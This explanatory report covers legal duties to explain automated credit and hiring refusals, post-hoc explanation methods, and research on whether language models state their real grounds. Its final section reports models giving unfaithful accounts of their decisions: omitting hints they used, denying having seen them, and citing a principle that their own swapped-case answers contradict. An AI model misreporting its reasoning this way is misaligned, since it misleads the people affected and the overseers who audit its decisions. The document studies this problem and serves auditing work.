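The CFPB had issued two circulars on how these duties apply to newer scoring systems. Circular 2022-03 covered adverse action notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered how to use the sample forms properly. The 2023 circular, which the banking compliance service Compliance Alliance reproduces, warned that lenders break the law if they give overly broad or vague reasons. A lender's explanation had to be specific as well as accurate, so that it did not obscure the principal reason.

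In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. Its acting director, Russell Vought, wrote in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He also wrote that the agency was cutting back its enforcement and did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. He added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

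The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that the withdrawal left the lender's duties intact because the CFPB had not changed the Act, Regulation B or the official comments. It adds that courts could still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they found it persuasive. NCLC writes for consumers' lawyers, who benefit from this reading, but the CFPB's notice supports it by describing guidance as generally non-binding. NCLC slightly overstates its case when it says that the CFPB criticised no specific interpretation in the notice. In a footnote, the CFPB criticised one about fees for account information, but it did not criticise either circular on adverse action notices.

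A lender with a complex model therefore has the same duty as before. Regulation B contains no exception for models that their owners cannot explain, and a lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for its decision cannot write a compliant notice. Lenders no longer have official guidance applying that duty to complex models. They did gain some practical protection, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

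The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026 through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published at 91 Fed. Reg. 21620 that took effect on 21 July. Its best-known change removed the "effects test", which Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes as a ban on lending practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It kept the duty to send adverse action notices, and the CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still includes them.

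The amendment nevertheless makes an accurate notice less useful to some applicants. Suppose a bank truthfully cites length of residence as its reason for refusing an applicant, and this factor leads it to refuse far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Under the effects test, the applicant could have started a discrimination claim from that reason without proving that the bank intended to discriminate. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not allow such a claim. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree.

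A lender that gives false reasons still takes a risk in discrimination cases. Regulation B still forbids treating applicants differently on a protected ground, and under the official commentary a lender breaks the law if its stated reason is a pretext for such treatment. If a bank cites employment when its model never used employment data, it will be harder to believe if the applicant later accuses it of intentional discrimination.

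A further rule in May 2026 removed the reasons for denials from the data that lenders must report on small business loans. Businesses can still obtain the reasons for their own refusals, but the CFPB will not receive them in this data and so cannot use it to look for suspicious patterns in them across many lenders.

### Who enforces the duty?

The applicant's notice must name the federal agency responsible for her lender. Several agencies share enforcement. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the financial regulators, and said it would limit its own enforcement to what the law requires. State attorneys general can also bring actions under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that created the CFPB.

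The cutback probably matters most for non-bank lenders. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) says that the Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFPB enforcement authority over these companies generally. The CFPB shares jurisdiction over banks with three federal banking regulators, which can examine a bank even if the CFPB does not, but an online lender without a banking licence has no such regulator.

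Applicants can also sue, so the official comments matter in court as well as in an inspection. But an applicant needs some reason to think her notice is false before she pays a lawyer, and Regulation B does not give her a right to inspect the model or see how similar applicants scored.

Regulation B's duty to give reasons also applies only to credit, so a job applicant rejected by a computer cannot use it to demand an explanation. In 2024 the CFPB issued another circular, on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion. NCLC classes that circular under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The CFPB withdrew it in the same notice.

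### How the American and European duties differ

Testing the same letters against both Regulation B and the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the Vienna case, shows the difference most clearly. In this example, the applicant's debt and missed payments are the principal reasons for her refusal, and the decision is fully automated.

| What the bank writes | Regulation B | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
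| "Unstable employment", which the model never used | Not allowed, because the system did not score it | Not allowed, because it does not describe the procedure actually applied |
| "Your score was 0.62, and we require less than 0.5" | Expressly insufficient | Probably insufficient, because it explains neither the procedure nor her data's part in it |
| "Level of debt; delinquent credit obligations" | Sufficient | Probably insufficient, because two labels hardly describe a procedure |
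| "With 300 euros more income a month, you would have got the loan" | Probably insufficient, because it does not state the principal reasons | A court may accept it |

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the sentence on income. The applicant's income lowered her estimated risk by 0.05, so it was not a reason for the refusal. The sentence can still be true, because more income might have lowered the risk further and taken her below the limit. An American lender that sent only this sentence would omit the debt and the missed payments. A European court could find the sentence clear enough to be useful, but the applicant would still not know that her file contained missed payments.

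The American notice gives a true reason, "length of residence", but leaves the applicant to guess what the bank concluded from it. She may assume the bank thinks she is about to move again, when the model has only found a pattern in old data. The bank never said she was about to move, and Regulation B does not require it to correct her. A European bank has to describe its procedure, which should prevent some of these misunderstandings. But a longer description contains more statements that could be false, and the applicant can check few of them.

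Neither duty protects her well against a false reason that fits what she knows about herself, as in the letter about unstable employment. Regulation B makes it easier to show that the letter is illegal, because an investigator only has to compare the stated reason with the factors the model scored. But someone still has to suspect the letter and obtain the list of factors.

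## How can a convincing explanation misdescribe a scoring model?

A bank gives a false reason if it blames unstable employment for refusing credit when its model never used employment data. It can also mislead an applicant with reasons that the model did use. The common explanation methods all require the bank to make choices, such as whom to compare the applicant with, and different choices can put different reasons in the letter she receives. The letter rarely mentions these choices, so she will probably read the reasons as plain facts about the model.

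### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates the bank's model with a simpler one that is meant to be accurate only for records similar to the applicant's. The bank's software makes many altered copies of her record, with a little more debt in one and a longer time at the same address in another. It scores every copy with the real model and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her record. The formula's coefficients, one for each item of data, become the feature attribution.

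The bank has to decide how many copies to make and how far they can differ from her record. Suppose the model's risk estimate rises with debt up to 20,000 euros and then stays level, and the applicant owes 25,000. If debt in the copies ranges from 23,000 to 27,000 euros, it doesn't affect the score and gets a coefficient of zero. If it ranges from zero to 50,000 euros, it gets a positive coefficient. Each formula describes the model reasonably well over its own range. But a letter based on the narrower range would not mention debt, even if she would have got the loan had she owed nothing.

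Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, reject explaining refused loans with a linear formula fitted around the refused applicant. They point out that the nearest suitable approved applicant may be far from the refused one, and that the formula may not hold over that distance.

LIME's explanations can also be unstable. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, warns that two nearly identical people can get the same output but very different explanations, and argues that no method that approximates a complex model with a simpler one can avoid this. That may be too pessimistic, since Bordt and colleagues cite work on choosing the neighbourhood width in a principled way and measuring the uncertainty in the result.

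### Dividing a score among its factors

Shapley attribution compares the refused applicant with somebody else. Nair and his co-authors at the US bank Wells Fargo describe a version for adverse action notices. In their version, a bank picks a reference applicant whom its model would approve, calculates the difference between the two applicants' scores, and divides it among the factors on which they differ.

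They prefer to measure the difference in log-odds. If p is the predicted probability of default, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the applicant's score of 0.62 is her predicted probability of default, her log-odds are about 0.49, and the bank's limit of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0.

If the model simply adds up a contribution from each factor, the division is easy, because each factor's share is the difference between its contributions for the two people. It becomes harder when factors interact, for example when heavy use of credit cards counts against people only if they have a short credit history. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players, and the same rule can divide a score. Starting from the reference applicant's record, the bank replaces one factor at a time with the refused applicant's value and notes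 how much the score changes. The change can depend on the order of the replacements, so the bank averages over every possible order. The share of factor k is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of factors.
- S is a set of factors that does not include k. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's score for an artificial record that has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest.
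- v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) is how much the score changes when factor k is replaced after the factors in S.
- |S| is the number of factors in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

The shares always add up to the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's, but the bank has to choose the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues list several options, including a record with very high values on every factor, a record with median values, and the point closest to the refused applicant at which the model would approve her. They don't choose between these, and their method works with any of them.

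In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the choice of reference applicants affected the leading reason for refusal far more than the model's errors did. They simulated five sets of credit data and took 400 refused applicants from each. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 randomly selected applicants who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated as most similar to that applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of the refused applicants. When they kept the references fixed and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula used to simulate the data, it changed for only about 7 percent.

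SHAP, the best-known form of Shapley attribution, compares the applicant with a whole reference population, and the choice of population can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues show this with an invented dataset of two groups, such as men and women. When they changed the reference population from one group to both, nearly all of the attribution moved from one item of data to another.

The bank also has to decide which data to treat as a single factor. Utilisation is a person's balance divided by her credit limit. If the bank replaced only the balance, the model would score a record that nobody could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace balance, limit and utilisation together. A group's share generally differs from the sum of the shares its variables would get separately, so grouping can change which reasons come first.

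### A notice that omits the largest effect

Averaging over the orders also determines how to divide effects that two factors produce together. Shanklin and colleagues use an example to show how this can lead to a questionable notice. A refused applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a delinquency (a late or missed payment) and many recent credit inquiries. The short history and high utilisation add 4 to her log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her record. Her log-odds are 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 higher than a reference applicant's with none of these problems.

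Replacing the reference applicant's utilisation adds 4 if the short history is already in the record, and otherwise adds nothing. The short history comes first in half of all orders. In the formula, four of the sets S include it:

- The set containing only the short history has a weight of 1! × 2!/4! = 1/12.
- The two sets that contain it and one other factor have weights of 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12 each.
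- The set of all three other factors has a weight of 3! × 0!/4! = 1/4.

These weights add up to 1/2, so utilisation's share is 1/2 × 4 = 2. The same calculation gives the short history a share of 2.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

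If the bank names the two factors with the largest shares, the notice lists "delinquency" and "inquiries". But improving either of the other two factors would lower her log-odds by 4, more than improving either listed factor would. If the credit bureau had reported her utilisation incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

The model used both named factors, and both raised her score, so neither reason is false. Whether the notice complies with Regulation B depends on whether utilisation was also a principal reason, and the regulation does not define "principal reason" precisely enough to settle that.

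Shanklin and colleagues argue that the alternative rule, ranking factors by how much the score would fall if each one improved alone, fails in other cases. Suppose the model adds 4 to the score if an applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both. An applicant with both problems gains nothing by fixing only one, so the rule gives each factor an effect of zero, and a notice based on it would leave out the penalty of 4. Shapley attribution would still give each factor 2, as in the original example, even though fixing one factor removes the whole penalty in that example and none of it here.

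The example is invented and its numbers are large, so it does not show how often real notices go wrong in this way. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, refused applicants differed from their references by only 1.48 on average.

### Searching for a change that would have worked

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the bank's software looks for the record closest to the applicant's that the bank's model would approve, and reports the differences between the two. This avoids dividing the score. Formally, the software looks for the record x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ τ, where x is the applicant's record, f is the model, τ is the highest score the bank accepts, and d measures distance.

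The bank has to choose d, and no natural unit makes a euro of income comparable with a year in a job. It could divide each change by how much that item typically varies among its customers. Suppose the applicant could qualify with 300 euros more income a month or with one more year in her job. If monthly incomes typically vary by 1,000 euros and job tenure by five years, the distances are 0.3 for income and 0.2 for tenure, so the bank's letter advises her to stay in her job another year. If the bank measures the variation among richer customers, whose incomes vary by 3,000 euros, the distance for income falls to 0.1, and the bank advises her to earn more.

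The resulting advice may also fail in practice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few items of data:

- Each suggested change corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant might earn more by changing jobs, but that would reset her job tenure, and the bank could then refuse her again.
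- The spread of values in the bank's data is enough to put different changes on a common scale. It does not show which change is easier for this particular applicant.
- The explanation does not affect decisions elsewhere in her life.
- The model stays the same over time, gives only a yes or no, and always responds in the same direction to a change in a given item. If the bank retrains its model while she is saving, the promised approval may never come.

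A sentence such as "with 300 euros more income a month, you would have got the loan" was true on the day of the refusal, but the applicant will probably read it as advice for the future. It can also leave out whatever counted most against her because, as Barocas and colleagues observe, a counterfactual explanation like this highlights what was nearly good enough.

The bank will often have many such sentences to choose from. Bordt and colleagues tested a common type of complex model on a German credit dataset with 20 items of data per person and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They then generated several counterfactuals for a typical individual from one model, and fewer than half of them also worked on a second model that had reached the same decision about that person.

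### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Testing explanations for faithfulness may not settle which is best, because the tests differ too. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Krishna and colleagues, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, to show that measures of faithfulness vary substantially in what they require. They compare three established measures in detail. In all three, s(x) is a score that increases with the model's support for the output the bank is explaining. For a refusal, s can be the log-odds of default.

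**Infidelity** = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

I is a change to the applicant's data, φ·I is the effect on the score predicted from the attributions, and the term in square brackets is the actual effect. The tester averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual effects over many changes. A lower average means a more faithful explanation.

**Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only the named factors kept)

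A lower result is better, because it means that the factors named in the explanation nearly account for the score by themselves.

**Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with the named factors deleted)

A higher result is better, because it means that the score depended on the named factors.

For credit data, a tester can delete a factor by replacing it with the reference applicant's value. The example of the four factors then gives these results:

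| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 |

The notice based on Shapley shares does better on sufficiency. Delinquency and inquiries raise the log-odds by 5.5 without any other factor, while utilisation adds nothing unless the short history is also present. Because of this dependence, deleting utilisation removes the entire joint effect, so the other notice does better on comprehensiveness.

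Yet another explanation scores best on infidelity. If the tester deletes one factor at a time, the actual effects are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so a list of these numbers has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley shares are wrong by 2 for both the short history and utilisation, so their infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. But the two largest numbers on the list with zero infidelity are for the short history and utilisation, and a notice naming those two does worse than the Shapley notice on both sufficiency (5.5 against 4) and comprehensiveness (4 against 5.5).

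Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with a different invented model and three explanations of it, each of which does best on a different one of the three tests. Adding an item of data never lowers this model's score, so the conflict between the tests does not depend on unusual behaviour in the model.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should accurately describe what the model does, but when a notice lists two reasons for a refusal, it is unclear what is being claimed about them. The notice could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, or that they were enough to cause it. A numerical attribution could predict what would happen if each factor changed, or only rank the factors. Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness check different claims, so both can be correct when they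 disagree. The researchers therefore don't treat the disagreement as measurement error or as evidence of rival ideas of faithfulness.

They argue that an auditor should choose a test by considering what the explanation is about, what the applicable rules require, and what the disclosure is for. This narrows the options but doesn't always leave only one. American notices, for example, are supposed both to help people find errors in their records and to justify the refusal. The first purpose gives the auditor a good reason to use comprehensiveness, which tests what would happen if a named factor changed, while sufficiency may be the more natural test for the second.

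### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application. The bank groups related data into factors that it can name in a letter, calculates each factor's Shapley share against an approved reference, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to scoring every possible notice of a given length with a particular test of faithfulness and sending the one with the best score. They then ask whether the setting justifies that test.

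A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it is fairly clear that the reference profile she is compared with should reflect the standard for approval, preferably close to the cutoff. One of the two methods in the CFPB's comments compares applicants with those who just passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration in the paper uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each item of data. Comparing a refused applicant with that profile may show where she falls short of an excellent record, which is not necessarily why she was refused.

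They find good arguments both for and against dividing a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Dividing it avoids counting it twice, but the notice may then omit a factor that would have made a large difference. Regulation B does not require a lender to say how much each factor contributed, so it does not require Shapley shares. It has no other rule for joint effects either, so even an honest bank has to decide for itself whether to divide them. Their analysis covers only refusals made by the model alone, not anything an employee adds.

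### Tests on credit models

The best evidence on how explanation tools perform on credit models comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. The study tested tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools. The researchers used a representative sample of US credit records from 2009 to 2017 to train models ranging from a simple logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Each company then used its own tools to identify what drove the models' refusals.

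The researchers changed the data that each tool had identified, in the applicant's favour, and measured how much the predicted risk fell. This resembles the comprehensiveness test. They then made the same kind of change to randomly chosen data and to data closely correlated with the identified data. They also checked whether other applicants with similar identified data were likely to be refused.

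Some tools did reliably better than the random and correlated choices, even on complex models, but others did no better than chance. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for the complex models. A lender using one of the weaker tools could send notices that read as well as any other lender's, even though the reasons in them were no better than ones picked at random.

The good tools often disagreed about narrow items, such as whether payments 30, 60 or 90 days late mattered most, but they mostly agreed when the researchers grouped related items under headings such as "mortgage delinquency". Credit notices use broad headings, so disagreement among tools may do less harm than it would if notices listed precise items. Grouping doesn't help in the example of the four factors, because the competing reasons belong under different headings.

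The study could not show that any tool found the true reasons, because nobody knew the right answers for these real records. The researchers could only compare the tools with each other and with their benchmarks. The data provider also masked the descriptions of the inputs, so the researchers could not translate the results into the reasons that applicants would receive. The tools date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how any particular product performs today.

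### When the bank benefits from the choice

A bank that is trying to be accurate could make all the choices described so far. Bordt and colleagues consider a bank that would prefer the applicant not to challenge its decision. They argue that this bank doesn't need to invent a false reason, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.

In one experiment, four explanation methods gave markedly different results for the same person and the same model, which predicted income from 12 items of data. SHAP assigned a large influence to the first item, while a method based on counterfactuals assigned the most to the ninth. In another experiment, on medical data, two types of model agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a case in which both made the same prediction. A bank could therefore choose between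 two equally accurate models partly for the explanations they produce.

Suppose the applicant's debt is the leading reason when the bank compares her with one group of approved customers, and her recent move is the leading reason when it uses another. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, she could object to the use of her move much more easily than to that of her debt. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer the group that puts debt first, and it can truthfully say it used an established method. If the letter gives only one reason, she will not find out about the other group.

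A bank can also influence which factors appear in the notice by how it groups them. It could count card debt, a car loan and an overdraft as three factors, each too small to be listed, or as a single factor that leads the list. Barocas and colleagues note that anyone who discloses only part of a model gains power over the people who depend on that disclosure, and may use that power to serve their own interests. A bank could reduce this power by giving each applicant many explanations, or by letting her test changes to her data, but doing so often enough would eventually reveal the model, which most lenders want to keep secret.

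A bank could also deliberately make its explanations misleading. Bordt and colleagues cite several papers showing that this is possible with common post-hoc methods, though the papers don't show whether any lender has done it. Bordt and colleagues think an outside examiner could find some of these manipulations by reading the code. They worry more about ordinary choices, because it is hard to prove that a bank picked one reasonable setting over another for a bad reason.

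They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve their legal purpose when the parties' interests conflict. They also argue that a complex model generally has no single true reason for its output, so nobody can say which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. Shanklin and colleagues' account suggests a narrower conclusion. Once somebody specifies what a notice claims, and against which comparison, the claim's truth can be checked. The bank then has freedom mostly because nobody else has specified these things.

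### The case for post-hoc methods

Leonelli objects that a post-hoc explanation has no formal relationship to the process that produced the output, so an applicant who disputes the explanation is disputing an approximation. This is largely true of LIME, which fits a second model. The objection is less convincing for the Shapley method that Nair and colleagues propose, which takes every number from the bank's own model. A bank can calculate the shares exactly when there are only a few factors. Sudjianto and Burakov used six groups of data, which required 2⁶ = 64 model evaluations for each reference applicant. The number of evaluations doubles with every added group, so a bank that treated forty items separately would generally have to use approximations, or shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

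Exact calculation makes the explanation accurate about one comparison, even if that comparison is inappropriate. Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov say that Shapley's rule does not determine the choice of references. The total is correct whichever references the bank uses, so a correct total does not show that the references are appropriate.

A fixed protocol would address part of this problem. Before using the model, the bank would write down its reference group, how it groups the data, its method and all the settings, and then apply them to every applicant. It could no longer look at one woman's results and choose the reason she is least likely to contest. It could still choose a protocol that favours the bank across all its customers, for example one that rarely puts a change of address first. To prevent that, a regulator would have to set the protocol or require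 the bank to justify it. The CFPB's two comparison methods are a small step in this direction, though lenders are allowed to use other methods that produce similar results.

Post-hoc methods are also more useful to people who can run them than to people who only receive the results. Developers use them to find faults in their own models, and Bordt and colleagues accept them in such cooperative settings. They are more sceptical of auditors using them, arguing that an auditor with enough access to test the explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly, for instance by checking whether the model treats similar men and women differently.

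That is good advice for detecting discrimination, but it would not show whether the bank's letters are accurate, which the law also requires. To check their accuracy, an auditor has to compare the reasons in the letters with the model's behaviour. She can repeat the calculation with a different reference group and see how many leading reasons change. She can also use FinRegLab's benchmark to check whether the bank's reasons do better than randomly chosen ones. Both checks require access to the model, which the applicant does not have.

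## Do language models state the real grounds of a decision?

An organisation can use a language model to explain decisions in two ways. In the first, the language model makes or recommends the decision and also gives the reasons. For example, an employer might give it an application and a job description, and ask whether to interview the applicant and why. In the second, another model makes the decision and the language model writes the explanation. For example, a bank might score applicants with its existing model, calculate Shapley shares for an applicant it refuses, and have a language model turn them into a letter.

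The bank's letter can be wrong because the shares misrepresent the scoring model or because the text misrepresents the shares. An auditor can at least check the text against the shares. The employer has no list of shares, only the language model's own account of the decision, so an auditor has to infer the real grounds from how the model behaves.

### Changing one fact in a job application

Suppose a 54-year-old woman applies for a job in a payroll office. The employer's language model recommends rejecting her because she has no experience with the firm's payroll software. An auditor changes one item in the application, leaves the rest alone, and asks the model again. The answers may vary from run to run, so she tries each version ten times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

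| Version of the application | Rejections in ten runs | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | The recommendation is stable |
| Age changed to 34 | 3 | Her age influenced the recommendation, and the explanation omitted it |
| Two years with the software added | 9 | The missing experience made little difference |

In the terms of *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), the explanation is incomplete because it omits her age, and may be unsound because it cites experience that made little difference.

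The auditor could also plant a hint, such as a line saying that a colleague found the applicant unsuitable, then check whether the recommendation changes and whether the explanation mentions the colleague. This method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' outputs in that experiment, but their written reasoning never referred to it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, later used hints to test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also reports that some reasoning models have denied seeing a hint that they demonstrably used.

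Reasoning models seem to explain their decisions more faithfully than ordinary models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, though that test used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

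It is harder to say whether the rates have improved since then. A hint test can detect an unfaithful explanation only when the model follows the hint, and newer models do this less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a vanishing signal. If fewer models fail the test, their explanations may have become more faithful, or the hints may no longer influence their answers. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company says it has no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

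### Supplying what was missing

Employers often reject applicants for lacking something, such as a certificate. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested reasons of this kind given by small open models. The candidates were encyclopedia entries about films and people, and the models had to pick the one that answered a factual question. When a model rejected an entry for lacking a specific fact, the entry contained that fact about 32 percent of the time. An employer could catch this mistake by reading the application.

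Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence stating it and asked the model to choose again. For comparison, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In one run of about 380 cases, only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant one did in 7. The stated reason therefore seems to have had some influence. A second group of models showed no clear difference, with 10 cases against 6.

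The clearest result came from adding irrelevant sentences to candidates' profiles. When the models had six options, such a sentence changed the choice more often if Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than if it went to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned (36 cases, against 9 of the reverse). Almost any change to a runner-up's profile may therefore affect the outcome. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on self-explanations, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that even deleting a comma can change a model's answer. The auditor in the payroll example should therefore also add an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and check whether the software experience has a larger effect.

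### Why the reasons sound right

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many reasons for turning someone down. People often cite experience when they explain a rejection, and seldom admit that age was a factor. A model can therefore produce a normal-sounding reason for a rejection without any information about what caused it.

Developers then tune the model, partly with ratings from people who compare its answers. The raters can see whether a reason is clear and sensible, but not the computation behind the answer, so they cannot directly reward a faithful reason over a merely sensible one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes users more likely to accept an explanation. They also cite studies in which people often found explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

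They themselves consider self-explanations highly plausible but of doubtful faithfulness. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer.

Mayne and colleagues examined successive versions of one open model, Olmo 3, and found signs that explanations may become more faithful during tuning, a later stage of training. Tuning therefore doesn't necessarily make explanations less faithful overall.

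### The case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues also have the best evidence that self-explanations are informative. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether an employee was likely to leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The two people differed in at most two items of data.

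The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

**Normalised gain** = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. Every model's explanations helped on average, with actual gains of 11 to 37 percent. Larger models did better within some families, but the most capable commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and more reasoning helped little.

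A model's own explanations were also better for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues argue. But the advantage was small. Other models' explanations produced gains of 28 to 33 percent, against 30 to 36 percent for the models' own, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. If a model mostly decides on sensible grounds, any sensible reason will help predict its behaviour fairly well, but that reason will be much less useful when the model has decided on a ground that nobody would expect.

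Some explanations made the predictions worse. In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The figure was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

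In the income task, changes in education and occupation were more likely to expose a misleading explanation, while changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference. The models seem mainly to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant data, so such cases don't show that they usually hide social bias.

### Can a reason be true if it leaves something out?

A stated reason can be true even if the explanation omits another influence on the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection to hint tests, arguing in its subtitle that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might notice the colleague's remark, look at the application more critically, and then reject the applicant because of a real gap in her experience.

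In the payroll example, the model still rejected the 54-year-old nine times out of ten after the auditor added software experience to her application. The experience may never have mattered, or her age alone may have been enough for a rejection. The auditor can tell which by changing both her age and her experience. If the model rejects a 34-year-old three times out of ten without the experience and not at all with it, the experience probably does matter. The stated reason would then be partly true, and the auditor would have been wrong to call it unsound after changing only one item at a time.

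This objection weakens the claim that models misreport their reasons whenever they leave out a hint, but it helps the employer much less. If changing the applicant's age cuts the rejections from ten to three, age was probably a main element of the recommendation, and a letter that mentions only software conceals it. She would also be wasting her money if she took a software course.

### Turning a list of numbers into a letter

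When the language model only describes another model's decision, researchers can measure its errors more directly. In the method introduced by *How good is my story?* (2024), one language model writes the explanation, a second extracts what the text claims about each factor, and the researchers compare these claims with the original table of Shapley shares.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used this method on refusals of credit, promotion and law school admission, and on decisions to send students to remedial classes. They took 100 people from each of four datasets. Five language models received each person's data and the three factors with the largest shares, and wrote the explanation. The researchers then checked whether the text gave each factor's value correctly, whether it got the direction of its influence right, and whether it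 put the factors in the right order:

| Language model | Values correct (%) | Directions correct (%) | Order correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Getting a factor's direction wrong is the most harmful error, because it presents something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. If errors were independent across the three factors each letter describes, about 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters and about 64 percent of GPT-4o mini's would give the wrong direction for at least one factor.

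Most of these errors sounded sensible, and Van den Bulck and colleagues call them plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never correctly described the effect of values like these. An applicant who reads that her lack of a checking account counted against her might open one, which would increase her predicted risk.

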